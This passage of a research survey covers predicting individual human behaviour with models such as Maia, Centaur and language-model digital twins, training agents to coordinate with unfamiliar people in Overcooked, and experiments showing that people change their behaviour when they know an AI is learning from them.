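The researchers behind *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* took a trained Maia network and continued its training on one player's games. They did this for 400 players. The gain of 4 to 5 percentage points was an average, and it depended heavily on how many games the player had played:

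| Games by the player | Maia for the nearest rating | Maia tuned to the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Tuning on 1,000 games made predictions worse, probably because the network fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Few people have played enough games for this method to work. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

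The tuned models kept their advantage late in the game, when almost every position was new, so they had learned more than favourite openings. They could also be used to identify players. The researchers took 100 games by one of the 400 players and checked which tuned model predicted that player's moves best. It was the right player's model 98% of the time. The method worked just as well on blunders alone, so people's mistakes are distinctive too. A gain of 5 points is small for any one move, but it adds up over 100 games, in which each player makes about 4,000 moves.

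Tang and colleagues reduced the data requirement to 20 games. They first replaced the rating band with a personal list of numbers for each of several hundred or more frequent players, and continued training Maia-2 so that the shared network learned to respond to individuals. For a new player, a second network finds the frequent players with the most similar styles. A weighted average of their lists becomes the new player's starting list, and further training adjusts only that list. On players the shared network had never seen, 20 games raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%, about the same gain the older method needed 5,000 games to achieve. Tuning Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games raised accuracy only to 51.9%.

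Personal data may add less when the population model is better. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) built on Maia-3 and gave each player rated above 2500 a list of numbers representing their style. The lists reduced the loss by only 0.4%. For players above 3000, they reduced it by about 1%, whereas adding a chess program's evaluations of the candidate moves reduced it by 22%. These players are among the strongest on the site and often find the best move, which leaves less room for personal habits. Amateurs may differ from one another more. Carlson also had to remove accounts that belonged to computer programs or had broken the site's rules. These accounts had supplied at least 76% of the data above 3000, so a model trained with them could easily have learned to predict machines instead of people.

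*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports a gain of just 0.5% from tuning Maia-2 to individual players, and argues that move-matching accuracy is a poor measure of style. Comparing whole games may be a better measure. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against opponents outside the group. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight.

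One method of personalising the models mainly brought the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones, while another mainly improved the choice of openings. With the second method, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of matching the eight models to the eight players, and the correct matching reproduced the real openings best. The models had therefore learned something specific to their players that carried over to unfamiliar opponents. However, Hanna also used a chess program to make bad moves less likely, so the models did not choose their moves entirely on their own.

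### One model for any experiment

Centaur is a language model meant to predict human choices in any experiment that can be described in words. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), its developers trained it on written versions of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. This is behavioural cloning on a very large scale. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

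The developers tested Centaur on people who were not in its training data. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) explains that each rival model used one set of parameters for all participants. Beating those models doesn't show that Centaur would beat a model fitted to the individual. The training text also mostly leaves out people's ages, personalities and backgrounds, which the developers hope to add.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. For an agent that only needs predictions, a more serious problem is the one Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They found that Centaur predicts choices well one step at a time, but that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from human data.

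The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes other experiments in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

### Simulating people from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave each participant's material to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study, and told it to answer new questions as that person would. They removed the test questions and close duplicates from the material. Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again.

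The survey column below gives the share of answers predicted correctly on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The games column gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Source of the prediction | Survey | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Language model with demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
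| Language model with interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Language model with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions based on demographic details were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, but interviews helped a lot. Randomly deleting 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only to 67.1%, so most of the benefit remained. In the games, interviews did not improve predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves, but not how they act when money is at stake.

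### The average answer and the individual answer

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their digital twins were language models, each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked to respond in that person's place. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared each twin's answers with the person's own.

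The study used two scores to compare each person's answers with their twin's. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, with distance measured as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
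| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 achieved by a model with no personal information. Twins can also be equally accurate but differ in how well they distinguish between people. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that both answer 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

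Neither score measures how well the twins estimate the group's average answer, which a model could get exactly right without being able to tell individuals apart. On average, the twins' mean was 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, about as inaccurate as the average of ten people's answers.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but their best correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1. The difference from Park and colleagues' results probably has more to do with the questions. In that study, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues' questions, like the economic games, covered newer and less closely related topics. Personal data seem to help most with questions that resemble what the person has already discussed.

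*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models can use a person's writing to predict their answers to personality questionnaires. Many models predicted scores close to the typical ones. Most people are fairly typical, so these predictions could still have a low average error, and the researchers therefore also looked separately at people with unusually low or high scores. GPT-4 showed the clearest signs of predicting individuals' scores, but only for some traits.

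### When an average model is enough

An average model may describe individuals well in some situations and badly in others. In *Human Behavior Models for Virtual Agents in Repeated Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Yin and Sun, 2015), 800 Americans chose an electricity tariff 24 times, once per simulated month. One tariff was cheaper by day, another at night, and the third had a flat price. After each choice, participants saw how much electricity they had used by day and by night. The amounts varied randomly around fixed averages, so a careful participant could learn which tariff was best.

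There were eight versions of the task. For each one, Yin and Sun fitted a range of models to most of the participants and tested them on the rest. The same kind of model described the average participant well in all eight. It forecasts this month's use, $\hat{x}_t$, by correcting last month's forecast:

$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_{t-1} - \hat{x}_{t-1})$$

The fitted values of $\alpha$ were between 0.86 and 0.99, so people based their forecasts almost entirely on the latest bill. In the model, people also have a 25% to 50% chance of keeping their previous tariff without thinking about it, and otherwise choose by the Boltzmann formula.

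When Yin and Sun fitted models to each person separately, this forecasting rule still fit most people best. But between 11% and 35% of participants, depending on the version, behaved more like Bayesian learners, who use all the earlier bills. People differed most when day and night use were far apart and varied little from month to month, and least when they were far apart but varied a lot. Yin and Sun suggest that careful people benefit from their care when the evidence is clear, but that nearly everyone reacts to the latest bill when the evidence is noisy.

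An average model is therefore most useful for predicting individuals when the situation leads most people to act alike. With only 24 choices per person, some of the classifications are probably wrong. People who follow the same rule may also have different values of $\alpha$. Still, the experiment shows that the best model of the average participant can misdescribe up to a third of participants, and they can't be identified from its average score.

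### How to score individual prediction

Researchers can test a model on new decisions by people in its training data, which measures what it has learned about those people. They can also test it on people who aren't in that data, to measure how well it will serve a stranger, perhaps after a few observations. A study assistant that gets new students every September needs this second test. Carlson prepared data for both tests by training on the first 85% of each player's decisions, testing on the last 15%, and keeping 10% of the players out of training entirely. Splitting by time matters because a random split can put games from the same evening in both the training and test sets, which makes later games look easier to predict than they are.

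The score also needs a baseline and a benchmark. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. For the interviews and surveys of Park and colleagues, this gives 72.8/79.5, or 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. A more informative figure is the share of the gap between the two that the model closes:

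$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 67\%$$

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, although people's agreement with themselves is often treated as the ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a student picks a hint over a full solution 80% of the time, at random. If she chooses twice, her choices match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, but a model that always predicts the hint is right 80% of the time. To find the real ceiling, researchers would need to know how likely each person is to give each answer, and two rounds of questions can't establish that.

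Simulated people also tend to vary less than real ones. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers had a smaller spread than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey, simulations based on demographic details had 70% of the human spread, and those based on interviews and surveys had 87%. In the economic games, the trained model with the lowest error predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

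Some narrowing of the spread of predictions is correct if the aim is to predict individuals. If predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.2, the average squared error is smallest when the predictions have 20% of the human standard deviation. At that correlation, twins with the right average and the full human spread would have an average squared error 1.6 times the variance of people's answers. Predicting the average for everyone would give a smaller error, equal to that variance.

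The same narrowing is a fault when simulating a population. Psychologists often measure an experiment's effect relative to the spread of answers, so too little spread makes effects look too large. Even with interview and survey data, Park and colleagues' simulations exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, partly for this reason. Developers who train cooperative agents with clones in place of people face a related risk, because an agent whose practice partners are too alike may be unprepared for real people.

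## Training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar people

An agent can learn to cooperate by practising with simulated partners, and the easiest partner to obtain is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but it works much less well when the agent has to cooperate with people.

### Why practice with copies fails

Suppose two players meet in a corridor. They score 1 point if both pass on the left or both pass on the right, and 0 otherwise. Each side is a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both players follow it. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one side by chance and score 1 every time. If 60% of people pass on the left, the agent will average 0.6 with people if it settled on left, but only 0.4 if it settled on right. Its training doesn't favour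 left, because both sides earn 1 with a copy.

Researchers can expose this problem without recruiting anyone by using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. If half the agents in the corridor game learn to choose left and half learn to choose right, they average 0.5 in cross-play and 1 in self-play. Cross-play is a standard test of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a new partner from the first encounter.

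The gap can be larger than in the corridor game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents averaged 287 points when paired with copies of themselves and 41 when paired with agents from other training runs.

An agent that watches its partner can do better. If each person in the corridor always keeps to one side, an agent that goes left the first time and then copies the person's last move will score 0.6 on average in the first encounter and 1 in every later one, which averages 0.96 over ten encounters. Self-play doesn't teach an agent to do this, because its copy never goes the other way.

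Wrong expectations about the other player do less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

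### Practising with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked to study how agents cooperate with unfamiliar people. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. They share the score and can't talk. The five kitchens pose different problems. In a cramped one the players bump into each other, and in another neither player can finish a soup alone.

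The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They used behavioural cloning to make one human model from each half. A reinforcement learning agent trained with the first model. The second, the "proxy human", stood in for people in the tests. The agent did best when it started with self-play and gradually switched to training with the first model.

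When paired with the proxy human, the agent that had practised with the clone scored far more than agents trained by self-play, and more than agents that had practised with a group of other learning agents. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, but the advantage was smaller and only sometimes statistically significant. The clone predicted these people's moves much less accurately than it predicted the proxy's, so even a poor human model can be a useful practice partner.

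A poor model was more harmful to an agent that planned its moves in advance. The planner did well when it planned using an exact copy of the proxy human. When it used the other clone, it could do much worse than a planner that assumed a perfect partner, because the players got stuck.

### Populations of partners

Human recordings are expensive, so other researchers looked for ways to do without them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play, which has two stages:

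1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 saved versions and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn from this partner population.

Partners from the separate runs follow different conventions, and the saved versions differ in skill. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them. In Carroll and colleagues' group, the partners kept learning. Agents that learn together tend to adopt the same habits, so practising with the group is not very different from self-play.

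In the experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. People delivered more soup with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human players, and they also preferred it as a partner. Including less skilled partners in its training helped considerably. When paired with a model standing in for a human, the agent made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

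This result doesn't show that human data are unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues' clones learned from about a third as much human play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues' clones did, and later experiments reversed the ranking in some kitchens.

### Partners with other preferences

Every partner in fictitious co-play tries to maximise the game's score, although some do it badly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is a problem. In one of the paper's kitchens, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. All the self-play partners learned to make onion soup, and so did the agent that practised with them. When its partner wanted to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions and ruined it.

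Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each simulated partner a private reward function:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \mathbf{w}^{\top} \boldsymbol{\phi}(s, a_1, a_2)$$

The list $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ records events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ measure how much this partner likes or dislikes each event. The researchers draw the weights at random and train each partner to maximise its private reward alongside a teammate that maximises the real score. They then discard partners that behave alike and train the final agent with the rest. Real people scored more with this agent than with the comparison agents, and rated it the most helpful.

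Yu and colleagues prove that for every fixed human policy there is a hidden reward under which a partner could reasonably follow it. This guarantees little, since a partner whose hidden reward is always zero could reasonably follow any policy. In practice, the partners can differ only in how they value events that the designer has listed. Someone who hates being crowded will be missing from the population if $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ doesn't record how close the players are. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their policy in response to the agent.

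### Partners with incompatible conventions

Partners can act differently without following different conventions. Two cooks might divide the work in the same way but walk around opposite sides of a counter. An agent that can work with one can work with the other, so including both adds little. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count a convention as new only if it scores badly with those already found. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. For convention $\pi_n$ it minimises

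$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

$J$ is the expected score of a pair of players, and $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with $\pi_n$. The first term rewards a high self-play score, and the second penalises a high cross-play score.

The third term prevents sabotage. With only the first two, an agent could put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game and see whether its partner picks it up. It could then cooperate only with partners that do, as a copy of itself would, and stop working with any others. This gives a low cross-play score even if both would otherwise divide the work in the same way. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake. To make handshakes useless, they start some games with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then continue with self-play alone and reward a high score. $J_M$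 is the expected score in these games. An agent that stops working whenever the plate is still there will lose points.

Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions for the ring-shaped kitchen and trained one agent to handle all of them. In tests with 25 people, it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without protection against sabotage and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People who played with an expert human averaged 3.25.

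The researchers also checked which conventions people used. The first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, accounted for about half of the situations that clearly matched a single convention. Three of the other seven almost never appeared. Twenty people mostly followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third, but nobody followed one convention throughout. A method that looks for incompatible conventions can evidently find ones that people rarely use. People played these games with the CoMeDi agent, though, and might have behaved differently with another partner.

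### Generating new partners

Any list of training partners leaves out the playing styles that fall between them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fills these gaps with a method called GAMMA. An encoder, like the one in variational preference learning, reads a recording of one player and summarises their style as a list of numbers, $z$. A second network takes $z$ and the game so far and predicts the player's next move. For each practice game, GAMMA creates a new partner by drawing a random $z$ and having the second network play in that style.

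The recordings can come from simulated partners, people or both. To combine them, the researchers train the networks on simulated play, adjust them with a few human games, and draw $z$ from around the average of the human recordings.

Eighty people then played one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens. The kitchens were Counter Circuit, which is one of the original five, and Multi-strategy Counter, where players can choose between onions and tomatoes. The table gives the average scores. "Direct" means the agent practised with the simulated partners or the cloned human, and "generated" means it practised with partners from GAMMA.

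| Source of the practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Population with a bonus for varied actions | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Varied population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

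Here the agent that practised with a cloned human scored about twice as much as the fictitious co-play agent, contrary to what Strouse and colleagues found. In the more complex kitchen it beat every agent that practised directly with simulated partners. Generated partners helped in most comparisons, but they couldn't supply a strategy missing from the recordings. The CoMeDi partners never learned to use tomatoes, so the partners generated from them didn't either.

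The combined version came first in both kitchens. In Multi-strategy Counter, its lead over the agent trained with a cloned human could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The paper's text gives leads of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but the scores in its table imply 20% and 9%.

### Estimating a partner's strategy during the game

GAMMA's agent has to learn for itself how to recognise different partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes this step explicit. Like GAMMA, the method summarises each style as a list of numbers, but it then sorts the lists into $K$ clusters, which serve as types. During practice, the agent is given its partner's cluster and learns a suitable response to each cluster.

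With a new person, the agent has to estimate the type. It starts with equal weights on all the clusters, and after each of the person's actions $a$ it updates the weight $w_c$ of cluster $c$:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\, p(a \mid c)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p(a \mid j)^{\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p(a \mid c)$ is the probability of the action for a partner from cluster $c$. At $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule. A positive $\alpha$ returns a little weight to every cluster at each step, so the agent never becomes too certain to revise its estimate of the partner's cluster.

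In the corridor game, suppose there are left-passers and right-passers, who each keep to their side 80% of the time. Someone goes left ten times and then switches to right. Under Bayes' rule, the agent must see eleven moves to the right before it considers her more likely to be a right-passer. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs only two, but this means two accidental moves to the right will also mislead it.

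Li and colleagues recruited 119 people for four-minute games in three kitchens with tighter deadlines. Their agent scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and a simpler agent that had practised directly with the partner population. People also rated teamwork with it as more fluent than with the simpler agent. The researchers excluded inactive players, and the reported statistics suggest that about 86 people remained in the comparison of scores. In tests with simulated partners, their agent did worse than the simpler one in the kitchen where neither player can finish a soup alone. Li and colleagues think it had practised with too many unhelpful partners, and so had rarely earned any points to learn from.

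### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Most of these agents were tested in the kitchens where they had trained. A home assistant would have to deal with a new person and a new kitchen at once. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares three training objectives that address parts of this problem. In these objectives, $S(\pi, \pi'; m)$ is the expected score when policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ work together in kitchen $m$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever varies in training.

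| Method | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Partner population | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[S(\pi, \pi'; m)\right]$ in one kitchen |
| Cross-environment cooperation | $\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[S(\pi, \pi; m)\right]$ |
| Cross Environment Co-Play | $\mathbb{E}_{m, \pi'}\left[S(\pi, \pi'; m)\right]$ |

In cross-environment cooperation, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, an agent trains by self-play in a large number of computer-generated kitchens. The resulting agents worked well with people, although they had only practised with copies of themselves. A likely reason is that a habit such as always walking clockwise works in one kitchen but not in the next, so the agent has to learn more general ways to share the work.

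Cross-environment cooperation doesn't remove conventions altogether. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested agents on a simple task in which two players must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained by cross-environment cooperation earned about half as much as agents trained by the team's own method, Cross Environment Co-Play.

Cross Environment Co-Play first trains separate self-play agents across many kitchens, saving copies of each from early, middle and late in training. It then trains a new agent with these copies as partners, again across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had already tried varying both partners and kitchens, without much success. Zhang, Liang and colleagues added the task of predicting the next state of the game, which requires the agent to anticipate its partner's move. Removing this task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

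Seventy-three people were each assigned to one of two kitchens, where they played a short game with each of six agents in random order. The Cross Environment Co-Play agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically for them. It still scored significantly more than all five, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The other agents included fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and cross-environment cooperation, but not GAMMA or the agent of Li and colleagues, so the experiment doesn't show which recent method is best.

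The researchers also looked for signs that the agent modelled its partner. A simple classifier could estimate from the agent's internal state how far a simulated partner had progressed in training, and the estimate improved during the game. For human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely tracked how much experience they said they had. The agent also acted on this information. With a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish another, but with an unskilled one it made sure at least one soup got started.

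Its partner population was less varied than CoMeDi's, scoring 0.30 against 0.43 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, so greater variety can't explain its lead over CoMeDi.

Kang and colleagues got similar benefits without generating new kitchens. They penalise simulated partners for entering certain states, such as standing in a particular spot, so the partners must find other ways to do the job. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the resulting agent scored an average of 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play. In an experiment with 40 people, the agent scored highest in all five original kitchens and bumped into people least often.

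### Staying close to human play

Another way to avoid strange conventions is to let the agent plan but penalise it for departing from human behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues took this approach in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). Their algorithm, piKL, starts with an imitation policy $\tau$, fitted to records of human play, and chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

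$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

$Q(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$, and the second term measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$. The solution is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} \tau(b)\, e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

If $\tau$ gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The agent imitates people when $\lambda$ is large and takes the most valuable action when $\lambda$ is close to 0.

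In the corridor game, $\tau$ goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. With human partners, going left is worth 0.6 and going right 0.4. The agent goes left 65% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 92% at $\lambda = 0.1$. If two such agents then train together from this starting point, they will settle on left, the side most people prefer, whereas agents trained by ordinary self-play settle on a side at random.

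The main test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe but need one another's help to make progress. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL to train agents for a version without messages between players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of these agents had higher average scores than any person who played more than two games.

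Unlike training with partner populations, this approach needs enough human games to fit a good imitation policy. That policy also usually models the population as a whole, so it will lead the agent to go left even with someone who always goes right, unless it takes that person's earlier moves as an input.

### Do simulated partners behave like people?

Researchers have judged simulated partners mostly by the agents trained with them, and much less often by comparing the partners with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) makes that comparison directly. It uses a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. The simulated partners have human limits: delays in perceiving and acting, a pause between actions, and an inability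 to notice small changes in speed or tilt. The size of these limits varies between partners.

Twenty people and 45 of these partners each played the game alone, controlling both sets of engines. The researchers described each player's behaviour with 22 measurements and calculated the distance between the two groups. The distance was 4.1, compared with 7.4 between the people and simulated players without the limits. Two random halves of the human group were only 1.2 apart on average.

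The limits made the partners' typical behaviour more human, but did not reproduce the differences between people. People held down the main engine for 562 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds between players. The constrained partners averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 49. An agent that practised with them would rarely encounter a partner as slow or as hasty as some real players. The human sample was small and drawn from the researchers' department and their colleagues, so people in general probably vary even more.

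This evidence covers one method in one game, but the Overcooked experiments suggest the same conclusion. Tomato soup was missing from two of the partner populations, and CoMeDi included conventions that people hardly used.

### Do simulated scores predict human scores?

Agents can score well in cross-play but poorly with people. For example, if a training method always produced agents that go right in the corridor, they would score 1 in cross-play and 0.4 with people. Pairing agents from different methods makes this less likely, but all the methods could still share a habit that people don't have.

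Tests with a proxy human can also understate the difference between two agents. Liang and colleagues found that their combined agent had little advantage over the agent trained with a cloned human when both played with a proxy. When they played with people in Counter Circuit, the combined agent scored 91 and the other scored 54. An agent trained with one clone can learn to exploit quirks that another clone shares but people don't.

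Tests with simulated partners sometimes rank agents in the same order as tests with people. Strouse and colleagues got the same order for fictitious co-play, training with a clone and self-play whether the partners were proxies or people. Cross Environment Co-Play came first in cross-play, with proxies and with people. But in Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests in Counter Circuit, fictitious co-play beat GAMMA by 107 to 74, while people in Liang and colleagues' experiment scored more than twice as much with GAMMA as with fictitious co-play, even when GAMMA learned from fictitious co-play partners. The two teams trained their agents differently, so these results may not contradict each other. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with four kinds of agent whose cross-play scores they have already measured, which would directly test whether those scores predict how well agents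 work with people. For now, simulated scores are useful for discarding bad agents but can't establish which of several good ones people will work with best.

### How far the human results reach

The human experiments are small and similar to one another. The Overcooked studies with published sample sizes had 25 to 119 participants, most of them recruited on crowdworking websites, and games usually lasted about a minute. In Liang and colleagues' study, 83% of the participants were under 38. An agent can also have a good average score while failing with a minority of players.

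The task is narrow too. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues, more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. Nearly all of them vary only the partners. The game has two players, a handful of actions and a score known to both players. A study assistant has no such score, because it isn't told whether a student would rather have a hint or a full solution. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and does not infer what people want.

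Even in Overcooked, the score doesn't measure everything that matters to people. Strouse and colleagues' participants clearly preferred the agent trained on a clone to one trained in a group of learning agents, though they delivered about as much soup with each. A person can also raise the score by doing most of the work when the agent is a bad partner.

People also changed during the experiments. Half of Liang and colleagues' participants were new to Overcooked, and their scores rose from game to game as they learned to play. Randomizing the order of the agents keeps the comparison fair, but a team's score still depends on how well the person and the agent adapt to each other.

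## Evidence that AI systems change the people they model

A feedback effect is a change that an AI system causes in the behaviour or preferences of the people it models, and so in the data it later learns from. People in the Overcooked experiments improved with practice, but they might have done so with any partner. To detect a feedback effect, researchers usually compare people who used a system with similar people who used a different one or none. Most of these experiments last minutes and measure choices or judgements. Changes in preferences are harder to detect. A student who stops asking an assistant for full solutions may want them less, or may only want the assistant to stop offering them.

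### Changing one's choices to teach a system

People may act differently simply because they know a system is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Each of 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other group did. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between the groups.

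These participants might have been trying to earn more in the later session. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 335 people and told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected about as many unfair offers as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups rejected roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations more than the control group.

Participants in these experiments gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. The bonus was 5% of the participant's earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. Unlike the control group, the groups training an AI also saw a webcam icon in every round, so feeling watched may explain part of the difference between the groups.

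In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same change in behaviour across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. They then invited participants to play again, telling them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool is more cautious about the motive and suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The second session shows that the change outlasted the instruction that caused it, but not that it lasts for months or affects how people bargain elsewhere.

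A model of human behaviour fitted to these choices would overestimate how often people in general reject unfair offers. It might still predict the participants quite well, because providing the training data changed how they play.

People who use recommenders have a more selfish reason to adjust their behaviour. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 657 people used a custom-built music player in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random whatever people did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. A third group, which received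 neither message, fell in between.

At the start, the researchers had also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have spent the session giving the algorithm information instead of enjoying the music.

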